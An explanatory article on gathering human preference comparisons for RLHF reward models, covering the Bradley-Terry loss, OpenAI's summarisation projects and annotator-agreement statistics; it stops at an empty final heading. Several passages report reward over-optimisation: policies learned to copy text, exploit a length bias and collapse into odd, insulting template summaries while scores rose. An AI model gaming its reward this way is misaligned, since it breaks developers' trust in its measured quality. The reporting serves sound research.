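# Collecting preference data for reward models: annotator agreement and coverage of lengths and situations

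## How comparisons between two responses train a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that comes after a language model has learned to predict text and to imitate written examples. The model being trained, which researchers call the policy, produces responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A training run produces far more responses than people could read, so the scores stand in for human judgement.

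People supply the data for the reward model earlier in the process. Each example is a comparison that consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response a human annotator thought was better. The reward model's quality depends heavily on whether annotators agree about the labels and whether the comparisons represent the prompts and responses the model will later score.

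### Why people compare responses

Developers ask people to write model answers for the imitation stage, but good written answers are expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) also note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that politeness, tone and creativity are hard to capture in one "correct" response. Choosing between two candidate answers takes less skill than writing one. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that one of the main reasons the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

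Rating each response out of five would also be easier than writing one, but a strict annotator's 3 and a generous annotator's 4 can express the same opinion, and one person's standard may shift during the day. When the same person compares two responses side by side, their strictness affects both equally, so it doesn't change which one they prefer.

A comparison shows only that an annotator preferred one response to the other, so both may be wrong or both right. Lambert notes that models can still learn from such pairs. Some interfaces also ask annotators how much better the preferred response is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8*, almost everyone reduces these ratings to a plain choice before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

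### One comparison, from prompt to label

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on responses from 21 language models. In the example, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's response is only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's response names Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response.

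The one-bit label records which response the annotator preferred, but not why. GPT-4's response was more accurate, but also longer and more cautious. A reward model trained on this pair alone could equally well learn to favour accurate, long or cautious answers. Separating these explanations requires more pairs, such as ones where annotators preferred a short correct answer to a long wrong one.

Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. For the OpenAI project *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a model that had already learned to summarise. During training, the reward model takes the prompt with one response at a time and gives that response a score. A formula then turns the two responses' scores into a predicted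 preference.

### The Bradley-Terry formula and the loss

Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y on prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

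The function σ is the logistic function. It turns any difference into a probability: a difference of zero gives 50%, and large differences approach 0% or 100%. Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

The logarithm is the natural one. Minimising this average amounts to finding the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable.

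| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the label favours A | Loss if the label favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Suppose the reward model scores response A one point higher than response B. It then predicts that 73% of labels will favour A. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap more strongly. The size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the other choice, which is 0.27 when the label favours A and 0.73 when it favours B. A label that contradicts the prediction therefore moves the scores about 2.7 times as strongly as one that agrees with it.

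These pushes can balance. If 100 people label the pair and 73 choose A, their combined push towards a larger score difference (73 × 0.27) equals the other 27 people's push towards a smaller one (27 × 0.73), so the difference stays at 1. The score difference therefore reflects how unevenly people's choices are split. Many collections have only one label per pair, so the pushes have to balance across pairs that the network treats as similar.

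The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction and the loss unchanged. Because both responses answer the same prompt, the added amount could vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the loss on any comparison. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily a better response than a piece of code that scores 1, because nobody compared the two. After training, Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

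Giving each response a single score makes a strong assumption about people's preferences. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of three scores can reproduce their choices. Lambert lists such intransitive preferences among the ways real judgements depart from the theory, along with preferences that drift during labelling or change with the framing of the question.

### How developers use the scores

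Most of the early large RLHF systems used the reward model for reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits the size of each update, raises the probability of responses that score well. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score, so that the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)]

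Here π(y | x) is the response's probability under the current policy, π_start(y | x) is its probability under the model from which training began, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If a response has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is about 3β, since log 20 is roughly 3. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy from producing only one kind of response, and keeps its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

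Liu and colleagues give a formula for the best possible policy under this reward, which shows how strongly β restrains the policy. For each prompt, the formula multiplies the starting probability of every response by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With β at 0.5, if one response scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e², about 7.4. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Direct preference optimization, a widely used alternative, inverts this formula to express score differences through the policy's own probabilities. It then trains the policy directly on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model.

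Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without training the policy further. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. When n is 64, the chosen response is on average at about the 98th percentile, by reward model score, of the responses the policy would write for that prompt.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n both select responses with unusually high scores. Each score can be treated as the response's real quality plus an error, so a response can score high because it is good or because the error is in its favour. If 64 responses to a prompt are equally good, best-of-64 returns the one with the most favourable error. Responses with such high scores are rare in a training set of ordinary samples, so the reward model has had little chance to learn the right score for them.

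Reinforcement learning also changes what the policy writes, so the policy can come to produce responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons annotators made. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated responses, which score well but which people judge poorly. They warn against relying on a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, because those pairs resemble the training pairs and the optimised policy's responses may not. If the training continues far enough, it leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while people like the responses less.

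### Agreement and coverage

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. Guessing gives 50%. Low agreement weakens the training signal because conflicting labels pull the two responses' scores together. That is the right result when the responses are about equally good, but people also disagree because one of them misread the prompt or hurried, or because two careful annotators want different things from a response. The loss treats all these cases the same way. Clearer instructions and closer supervision of annotators can raise agreement, as can selecting pairs in which one response is plainly better.

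Coverage is how well the comparisons represent the prompts and responses that the reward model will later score. A collection can have excellent labels and still lack medical questions, long answers, or responses like those the policy writes near the end of training. The reward model has to extrapolate on such inputs, and the two procedures that use its scores favour responses for which the extrapolated score is too high. Wider coverage costs money that could have paid for second opinions on existing pairs. It can also lower agreement directly, because a well-trained policy tends to write responses of similar quality, and people disagree more about which of two similar responses is better.

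### Human comparisons in 2026

Rewards now also come from sources other than human comparisons. In mathematics and programming, software can check an answer against a known solution or run tests on the code. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with such verifiable rewards, or with rubrics (lists of criteria for a good response), as a standard stage of training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. A language model often does the checking, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward then depends strongly on the checker's quality.

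Language models also label preferences in place of human annotators. Liu and colleagues cite results in which such labels match human ones for training on summarisation and dialogue, at much lower cost, though any bias in the judging model carries over into the reward. They regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since a check for correctness does not measure tone or helpfulness. The use of verifiable rewards is expanding beyond code and mathematics, however. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, lists chat and safety alongside those two subjects in a single stage of training on verifiable rewards.

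The leading developers still collect human judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the data used in later stages of training. Neither document gives quantities, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

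Open projects publish more detail. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes an RLHF stage whose data combine HelpSteer3, a set of human-annotated comparisons from NVIDIA, with votes from the public comparison site Arena and synthetic safety examples. Its generative reward model is a language model that judges two responses together. In the version that *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes, the model predicts a helpfulness score for each response and a ranking of the pair, and is rewarded during training for predictions close to the recorded judgements. That report cites several studies in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones, but both kinds need preference data to learn from.

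*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used an existing open reward model instead of collecting new labels, so it needed prompts on which that model's scores were usable. HelpSteer3 offered more diverse tasks, but the reward model could not reliably score responses to its prompts. During training on them, the reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. The recipe instead used prompts from HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset, and added a penalty for length.

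## What OpenAI's summarisation projects collected and found

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI used human comparisons to train language models to summarise text. The first project produced a model whose summaries the annotators liked much more than the researchers did. The researchers blamed the labels and changed how they collected them for the second project. Both projects used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read), and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The accompanying human-written summaries served as references.

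### Labels collected while the policy trained

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the annotators, who read a post or article and picked the best of four summaries. Reading the source takes time, and four options make better use of that time than two. The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to this case:

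P(b chosen | x) = e^(r(x, y_b)) / [e^(r(x, y_1)) + e^(r(x, y_2)) + e^(r(x, y_3)) + e^(r(x, y_4))]

The researchers expected the trained policy's summaries to differ a lot from the original model's, so they collected labels throughout training, which they call online collection. The policy wrote 2 million responses in a run, and training paused before response number n unless the labels numbered at least

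l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

Here N₀ is the number of labels at the start and N the number at the end. Under this schedule, the researchers had to collect 75% of the labels due during training by halfway through the run. They retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, each time on all the labels collected so far.

For comparison they also ran offline training, in which annotators judged only the original model's responses. On two simpler tasks, continuing a passage in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, this made no difference. With 5,000 labels each, the offline policy won 50% of the cheerful comparisons and 48% of the descriptive ones. On summaries, with 60,000 labels each, annotators preferred the online policy for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (Ziegler and colleagues give 71% for Reddit in their introduction and 64% in their table of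 results.)

This is direct evidence for labelling on-policy data, but it is weak because each figure compares only two training runs. With 1,024 posts per comparison, the choice of posts adds an error of only about 1.5 points, but training runs differ by much more than that. On Reddit, the online policy with 30,000 labels beat the one with 60,000 labels on 60% of posts, and it is hard to see why halving the labels would help. If chance can produce a gap of that size, it could also account for much of the gap between online and offline collection.

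### Annotators who rewarded copying

The policy trained with 60,000 online labels mostly learned to copy. It copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries whole from the source. Annotators still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles, though they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries.

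One advantage of copying is that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 of the policy's summaries from each dataset and found that the source supported every statement in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries. For a model trained to imitate the reference summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

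The agreement figures fit this suspicion. When two authors labelled the same Reddit summaries, they chose the same one of four 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time. The researchers report agreement between authors and annotators as 46% in the main text but 38% in the appendix. The 46% seems to be the annotators' agreement with each other, reported by mistake, since the main text's figure for the cheerful-continuation task matches the wrong row of the appendix table in the same way. If 38% is right, annotators agreed with one another more than with the authors, as they would if many of them shared a shortcut. The error margins are 2 and 5 points, so the difference is only suggestive.

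Online collection also made such problems harder to catch. Scale tested its annotators with benchmark questions on which several trusted annotators had agreed, and removed people who did badly. All the benchmark questions used the original model's responses. As the policy changed, its responses looked different from those in the benchmarks, so annotators could in principle tell test questions from real ones. The checks were also slow compared with training, so some of a weak annotator's labels might already have been used to train the reward model by the time Scale identified that person.

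Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting labels in batches instead. Annotators would label a batch of the original model's responses, and the researchers would train a reward model on those labels, then use the fixed reward model to train a policy. Annotators would then label the new policy's responses, and the cycle would repeat. The reward model would still be trained on on-policy data, though later, and the researchers would have time to inspect each batch before using it.

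### Training and checking annotators

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues began collecting labels in batches. They call this the offline setting, but unlike the offline runs of 2019, it included labels on the outputs of trained policies. Annotators compared two summaries at a time instead of four. According to OpenAI's announcement of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the researchers hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged.

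The researchers began by comparing summaries themselves and discussing their disagreements with a few early annotators. They then wrote instructions for a larger group. New annotators completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some comparisons they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

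During the main work, annotators first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, which Stiennon and colleagues call a "naive interpretation". This reveals ambiguities that someone who already knows the post would resolve without noticing. The annotators then read the post and marked their preference on a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was.

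Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators on the same pairs and show them where they differed. The researchers also labelled some pairs themselves and used those labels to set a confidence threshold for each annotator, above which they expected 80% of the annotator's labels to match theirs. They used only labels above that threshold when choosing between reward models.

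Most batches included pairs comparing a summary from an imitation-trained model with the human reference. Annotators preferred the reference at a roughly constant rate over the months, which suggests that their standards did not drift.

### How often people agreed

Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person had no preference. For the rest they report these rates:

| Who agreed with whom | Summaries compared | Agreement |
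|---|---|---|
| Annotators with researchers | Both from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation-trained model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | Both from the same model | 73% ± 4 |
| Annotators with researchers | Reward-model training data (estimate) | 73% ± 3 |
| Annotators with each other | Reward-model training data | 72% |
| Majority of three annotators with researchers | Training pairs with enough repeated labels | 77% |

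The annotators seem to have agreed with the researchers more often than the researchers agreed among themselves, but the 4-point gap is within the margin of error. The rates can be compared with those from 2019 by putting them on a scale where guessing is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%. On this scale, agreement between annotators and researchers rose from 17% in 2019, using the 38% figure, to 54% in 2020. Researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed, at 48% and then 46%. The comparison is approximate because the summaries were different, but it suggests that the training brought annotators close to the researchers' standard without making the task any clearer.

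Researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed a comparison first. Argument could therefore settle many of their disagreements, although people in a discussion may also give way to each other.

Annotators disagreed about one pair of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues picked out as difficult. A Reddit user was nervous about shopping for wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law and was having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A covered both worries but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses. Summary B accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law but left out the trouble with her bridal party. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. Annotators had been told that capturing the essence of a post ranked above accuracy, but also that there were no fixed rules for trading one against the other.

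### Removing weak labels and adding more

Stiennon and colleagues tried discarding labels that fell below each annotator's confidence threshold. Low-confidence labels improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but including them was better than leaving them out. Removing annotators with lower agreement rates did not help either. The researchers give no figures for these experiments. They had already dismissed the weakest annotators, so the finding applies to people who had passed a good deal of screening.

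In a later reproduction, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained new reward models on the data OpenAI released and sorted the validation labels by the annotator's position on the 9-point scale. Their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, predicted 79.5% of the labels at position 1 and 76.5% at position 9, but only 58.9% at position 4 and 58.1% at position 6. Huang and colleagues take 1 to mean very low confidence and are surprised by the accuracy there. Given how Stiennon and colleagues describe the scale, 1 and 9 are more likely to be confident choices of one summary or the other, with the hesitant choices next to the middle. If so, the hesitant labels were much harder to predict than the confident ones, though the model still did better than chance on them.

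The researchers collected only one label for most pairs so that they could include as many different comparisons as possible. Taking the majority label from three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the cost per pair. The researchers did not compare reward models trained on single labels and on majority labels bought with the same budget, so their results don't show which is the better use of money. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used the pairs that had several labels.

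To measure the effect of more data and larger models, the researchers trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000, which is three doublings, therefore raised accuracy by a little over 3 points.

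### Which models wrote the summaries

The released dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Their summaries came from human writers, imitation-trained models of several sizes, best-of-n sampling, and policies trained by reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues write that they "didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from" and chose what seemed best at the time. Each new reward model, from rm1 to rm4, learned from all the labels collected up to that point. Adding up the counts in their appendix shows how the mixture changed:

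| Reward model | Comparisons | Comparisons with a summary from reinforcement learning | Highest KL divergence among those policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 10,790 | 0 | – |
| rm2 | 41,914 | 0 | – |
| rm3 | 47,145 | 2,599 (6%) | 1.8 nats |
| rm4 | 64,709 | 14,680 (23%) | 19.0 nats |

The project's two final policies, trained against the small and large versions of rm4, ended at KL divergences of 18.0 and 14.0 nats. By this measure, they went no further than policies whose summaries annotators had already judged. A policy trained against rm3 to the same distance would have been far outside rm3's training data. But two policies at the same distance can still write quite different summaries.

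Huang and colleagues found that the released training data compare summaries from 47 combinations of sources, while the validation data cover 241. Their reward models' accuracy varied widely between batches of validation data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, ranged from 50.8%, about the same as guessing, to 77.1%. The largest model ranged from 63.4% to 77.1%. Some of this variation may come from unfamiliar policies and some from batches in which the two summaries were close in quality, but the accuracy figures alone can't separate these causes.

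### Topics, and the move to news articles

The Reddit posts covered a narrow range of subjects. Stiennon and colleagues kept posts from 29 subreddits (topic forums) that a general reader could understand. About two thirds of the 123,169 posts left after filtering dealt with relationships. The training set had 114 posts about cooking and 161 about books.

One of the researchers' tests may show an effect of this imbalance. They took reference summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum for embarrassing stories, and added "What should I do?" to the end. This makes the summaries worse, because the posts' writers are telling a story and not asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original summary higher only 34.3% of the time. The model had probably learned from thousands of relationship posts, whose writers often want advice, that a good summary ends with a request for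 it. The 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher 74.5% of the time, so its larger size made up for some of the imbalance in the data.

The policies transferred well to news articles, even though none of the human comparisons used for training involved news. On a 7-point scale, annotators gave the larger policy's news summaries an average of 5.25. A model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.40. Its summaries averaged 300 characters, while the policy's averaged 175.

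Transfer looks less impressive for the reward model. On pairs of news summaries, the larger reward model matched annotators' choices 66.5% of the time, about as often as annotators matched each other (66.9% ± 4.3). But the same appendix table shows that always choosing the longer summary would have matched annotators 62.4% of the time, achieving about three quarters of the model's improvement over random guessing. The model did use more than length, since it favoured the longer summary in only 64.7% of pairs, but this test can show little about what else carried over from Reddit.

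### Length

Stiennon and colleagues limited the effect of length by keeping only posts whose reference summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or parts of words), and by defining the policy's task as writing good summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Annotators still compared some longer summaries. Huang and colleagues found some of up to 169 tokens in the released data, but the median was 32 for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones.

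OpenAI reports that, even within the length limit, annotators tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies settled at the longest length allowed. To estimate how much length affected the results, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model that predicted the chance of an annotator preferring policy A's summary from which policies wrote the two summaries and log(length of A / length of B). Setting the logarithm to zero, which corresponds to equal lengths, lowered the share of comparisons that the larger policy won against the reference summaries from about 70% to a predicted 65% or so.

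The reward model also favoured length more than people did. The researchers asked annotators to improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other annotators to compare the two versions without knowing which was edited. When an edit shortened the summary, these annotators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time (these are the main text's figures; the appendix has 76.2% and 66.0%). When an edit lengthened the summary, the appendix reports similar rates for people (88.6%) and the reward model (89.2%), so the bias appeared when the better summary was the shorter one.

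A policy can't gain much from this bias when summaries are capped at 48 tokens. But the cap doesn't remove the bias, and it leaves the reward model with few examples of how people judge long summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also used the reward model to check the reference summaries they had discarded for length, and it scored them more than 0.5 lower on average. This proves little about the short ones, because a model with a length bias would score them lower anyway.

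### Over-optimisation of an earlier reward model

The researchers also tested how far a policy could optimise a reward model before its scores stopped matching annotators' preferences. They trained policies against rm3 with progressively lower KL penalties and asked annotators to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, annotators liked them less while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually higher scores were associated with worse summaries. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had a predicted reward similar to that of the top 1% of human-written references.

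The most extreme policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from the original model. Its summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so the divergence was more than 5 nats per token, which means the tokens it wrote were on average over 180 times as likely as under the original model. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics included the words "negatively effecting long term fitness progress both personally and academically thoght wise". Most of its other summaries followed the same template of odd spellings, insults and a plea for help, whatever the post was about, but they still gave a rough idea of the subject.

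Limited coverage is an obvious but untested explanation for the collapse. Only 6% of rm3's comparisons included a summary from reinforcement learning, and those summaries came from a policy at 1.8 nats. Rm4's data included summaries from policies at up to 19 nats, but Stiennon and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with rm4, so they can't show that the extra coverage would have delayed the collapse. They did test reward models of both generations with best-of-n sampling, but the largest n was 2,048, which gives a KL divergence of only 6.6 nats (log n − (n − 1)/n). Even a repeat with rm4 would not have isolated the effect of coverage, because rm4 also had more labels, cleaner data and better training settings.

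The reproduction by Huang and colleagues suggests that training on the final dataset does not guarantee that a reward model will resist exploitation. They trained their reward models on the released comparisons, which include those from OpenAI's optimised policies. Two of their runs with 1-billion-parameter models still drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85, where the policies ran words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 judged these summaries better than the references less than 20% of the time. The reward models were small, and the summaries came from different policies from OpenAI's, so OpenAI's labels may not have covered the mistakes that these policies learned to exploit.

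### Agreement on an optimised policy's summaries

Labels on optimised outputs are also harder to agree on. To study this, Stiennon and colleagues looked at pairs in which both summaries came from the same model at the same sampling temperature, so that no pair set a strong model against a weak one:

| Source of both summaries | Annotators with each other | Larger reward model with annotators |
|---|---|---|
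| Imitation-trained, 1.3 billion parameters | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 |
| Imitation-trained, 6.7 billion parameters | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| Optimised with human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |

Agreement between annotators fell by about 10 points after optimisation. The estimate after optimisation rests on few repeated labels, and the drop is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so this comparison alone would not be convincing. The reward model's agreement with annotators also fell, by about three times the standard error of that change. The pairs may have been closer in quality, or the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes by training against it. The researchers' agreement with each other suggests that the pairs were harder to judge. It ranged from about 80% when they compared an imitation-trained model's summary with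 a human reference to about 65% when they compared two summaries from one policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Stiennon and colleagues still collected many labels for the kind of pair that people found hardest to judge. Of the roughly 17,600 comparisons they added between rm3 and rm4, 8,293 (47%) were between two summaries from the same optimised policy. These summaries came from the two policies that had moved furthest from their starting point, so the comparisons widened coverage of the kind of summaries the final policies would produce.

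### Choices the researchers did not test

The second project produced much better summaries than the first, but the researchers changed so much at once that the improvement can't be credited to any one choice. They used larger models, trained them by imitation before using feedback, had annotators choose between two summaries instead of four, and collected labels in batches from annotators they had trained themselves. One of the four reviewers in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), NeurIPS's public reviews of the paper, asked whether the researchers had tested the claim that offline feedback beats online feedback. The paper contains no such comparison. Rohin Shah, commenting under *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a forum post about the project, thought the main benefit of batches was practical, because researchers can examine a large batch as a unit.

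Readers also disagreed about how much of the improvement came from better labels. In the comments on *on learning to summarize*, an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), one reader guessed that label quality and model size together explained most of the gain. Another had tried the 2019 method on music and labelled the data personally, so there was no gap between what the researcher wanted and what the annotator chose. The results were still disappointing, and this commenter suspected that the earlier reward model was too small to learn subtle preferences from so few examples.

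Nostalgebraist also objected that the annotators who judged the final policies seemed to be the same people who had labelled the training data. A policy trained on someone's preferences should please that person more than other policies would. Ziegler and colleagues had given the same warning about their own results in 2019, and the copying policy had shown how serious the problem could be. In the 2020 project's main evaluation, annotators agreed with researchers on 73% of the comparisons, as often as they agreed with each other, which was a partial safeguard.

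Another NeurIPS reviewer asked for more analysis of how the quality and diversity of the training pairs affect the reward model. The filtering experiments had briefly addressed quality. For diversity, the researchers varied the number of comparisons used to train the reward model but did not report varying which policies wrote the summaries. A direct test would be to train two reward models on equal numbers of labels, one with pairs from optimised policies and one without, and then train policies against each to the same KL divergence.

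## What annotator agreement measures

Annotators in OpenAI's second summarisation project agreed with each other 72% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they clearly shared some standard. But the agreement rate alone doesn't show how many of their labels were right, because it also depends on how hard the pairs were and whether annotators made the same mistakes.

### Correcting for chance

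Chance-corrected statistics compare raw agreement, the plain share of matching labels, with the rate that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If annotators choose each side about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and raw agreement of 72% gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44.

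Several statistics correct agreement for chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and estimates chance agreement from how often each of them chose each option. Fleiss' kappa handles larger groups and makes the estimate from everyone's pooled choices. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can treat the difference between "slightly better" and "much better" as a small disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used alpha when they pooled four labels per pair on a five-point scale, because Cohen's kappa takes only two annotators and researchers don't usually use Fleiss' kappa for ordered labels.

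Kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the rest. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a model should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, two annotators used the same single label for all 400 questions about whether a preference still held. Observed agreement and chance agreement were therefore both 100%, so the formula for kappa divides zero by zero and the result is undefined.

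Researchers who compare two models can run into a milder form of this problem. Suppose two annotators each choose the stronger model's response 90% of the time and agree on 85% of pairs. If the researchers record which side of the screen each annotator chose, and the order is random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. Recording which model won instead raises chance agreement to 82% and lowers kappa to 0.17, even though the choices are the same. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) warns of this effect when one model wins most of the comparisons.

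Agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and outside annotators labelled the same 209 pairs as better, same or worse. The two groups gave the same label 70% of the time and opposite labels 4.5% of the time. Leaving out "same" verdicts raised agreement to 77% and opposite labels to 6.5%. One group must still have called the other 16.5% ties. On pairs where both groups picked a side, they agreed about 92% of the time (77 / 83.5).

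Ties also caused most of the disagreement in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), where five annotators judged 120 pairs. Alpha was 0.47, and in 63% of the disagreements only one of the two annotators called a tie. When both picked a side, the average kappa was 0.68. For alpha, the researchers recorded which of six models had written the preferred answer. If they also used these model labels for kappa and the models won about equally often, chance agreement was about 17% and a kappa of 0.68 corresponds to 73% raw agreement. If they instead recorded whether annotators chose the left or right answer, it corresponds to about 84%.

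### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that two annotators each pick it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators make errors independently and each is right with probability p, then kappa for balanced choices between two options is (2p − 1)², so p = (1 + √kappa) / 2. Agreement of 72% gives a kappa of 0.44, which implies that each annotator is right about 83% of the time.

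| Agreement | Kappa | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 72% |
| 65% | 0.30 | 77% |
| 72% | 0.44 | 83% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 95% |

The calculation assumes that annotators are equally likely to be wrong on every pair. At the opposite extreme, everyone is right on 44% of the pairs and guesses on the other 56%. Agreement is again 72% (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5), but only 72% of the labels are right. If annotators are equally skilled, err independently and never do worse than guessing on any pair, their average accuracy must lie between these two cases, from 72% to 83%.

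In the summarisation project, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77% when Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three annotators' labels, which helps narrow this range. If every label, including the researchers', has an 83% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 92% of the time and should agree with a researcher on about 78% of pairs. If all the disagreement came from pairs on which everyone guesses, a majority would agree with researchers no more often than a single label would. The result is much closer to the 78% predicted in the first case, so a good part of the disagreement was probably random error that extra labels can average out.

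By the same reasoning, annotator agreement does not necessarily limit a reward model's accuracy. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, each labelled by at least three people with a master's degree or higher. The experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and the researchers treat this figure as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. That is correct only if neither report is better in any of the disputed pairs. If the experts instead make random errors on every pair, a model that always picked the better report would match a single expert about 83% of the time and the majority label about 92% of the time. The researchers' best model reached 65.7%, so it may have had much more room to improve than the 71.4% figure suggests.

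### Annotator skill and the quality gap

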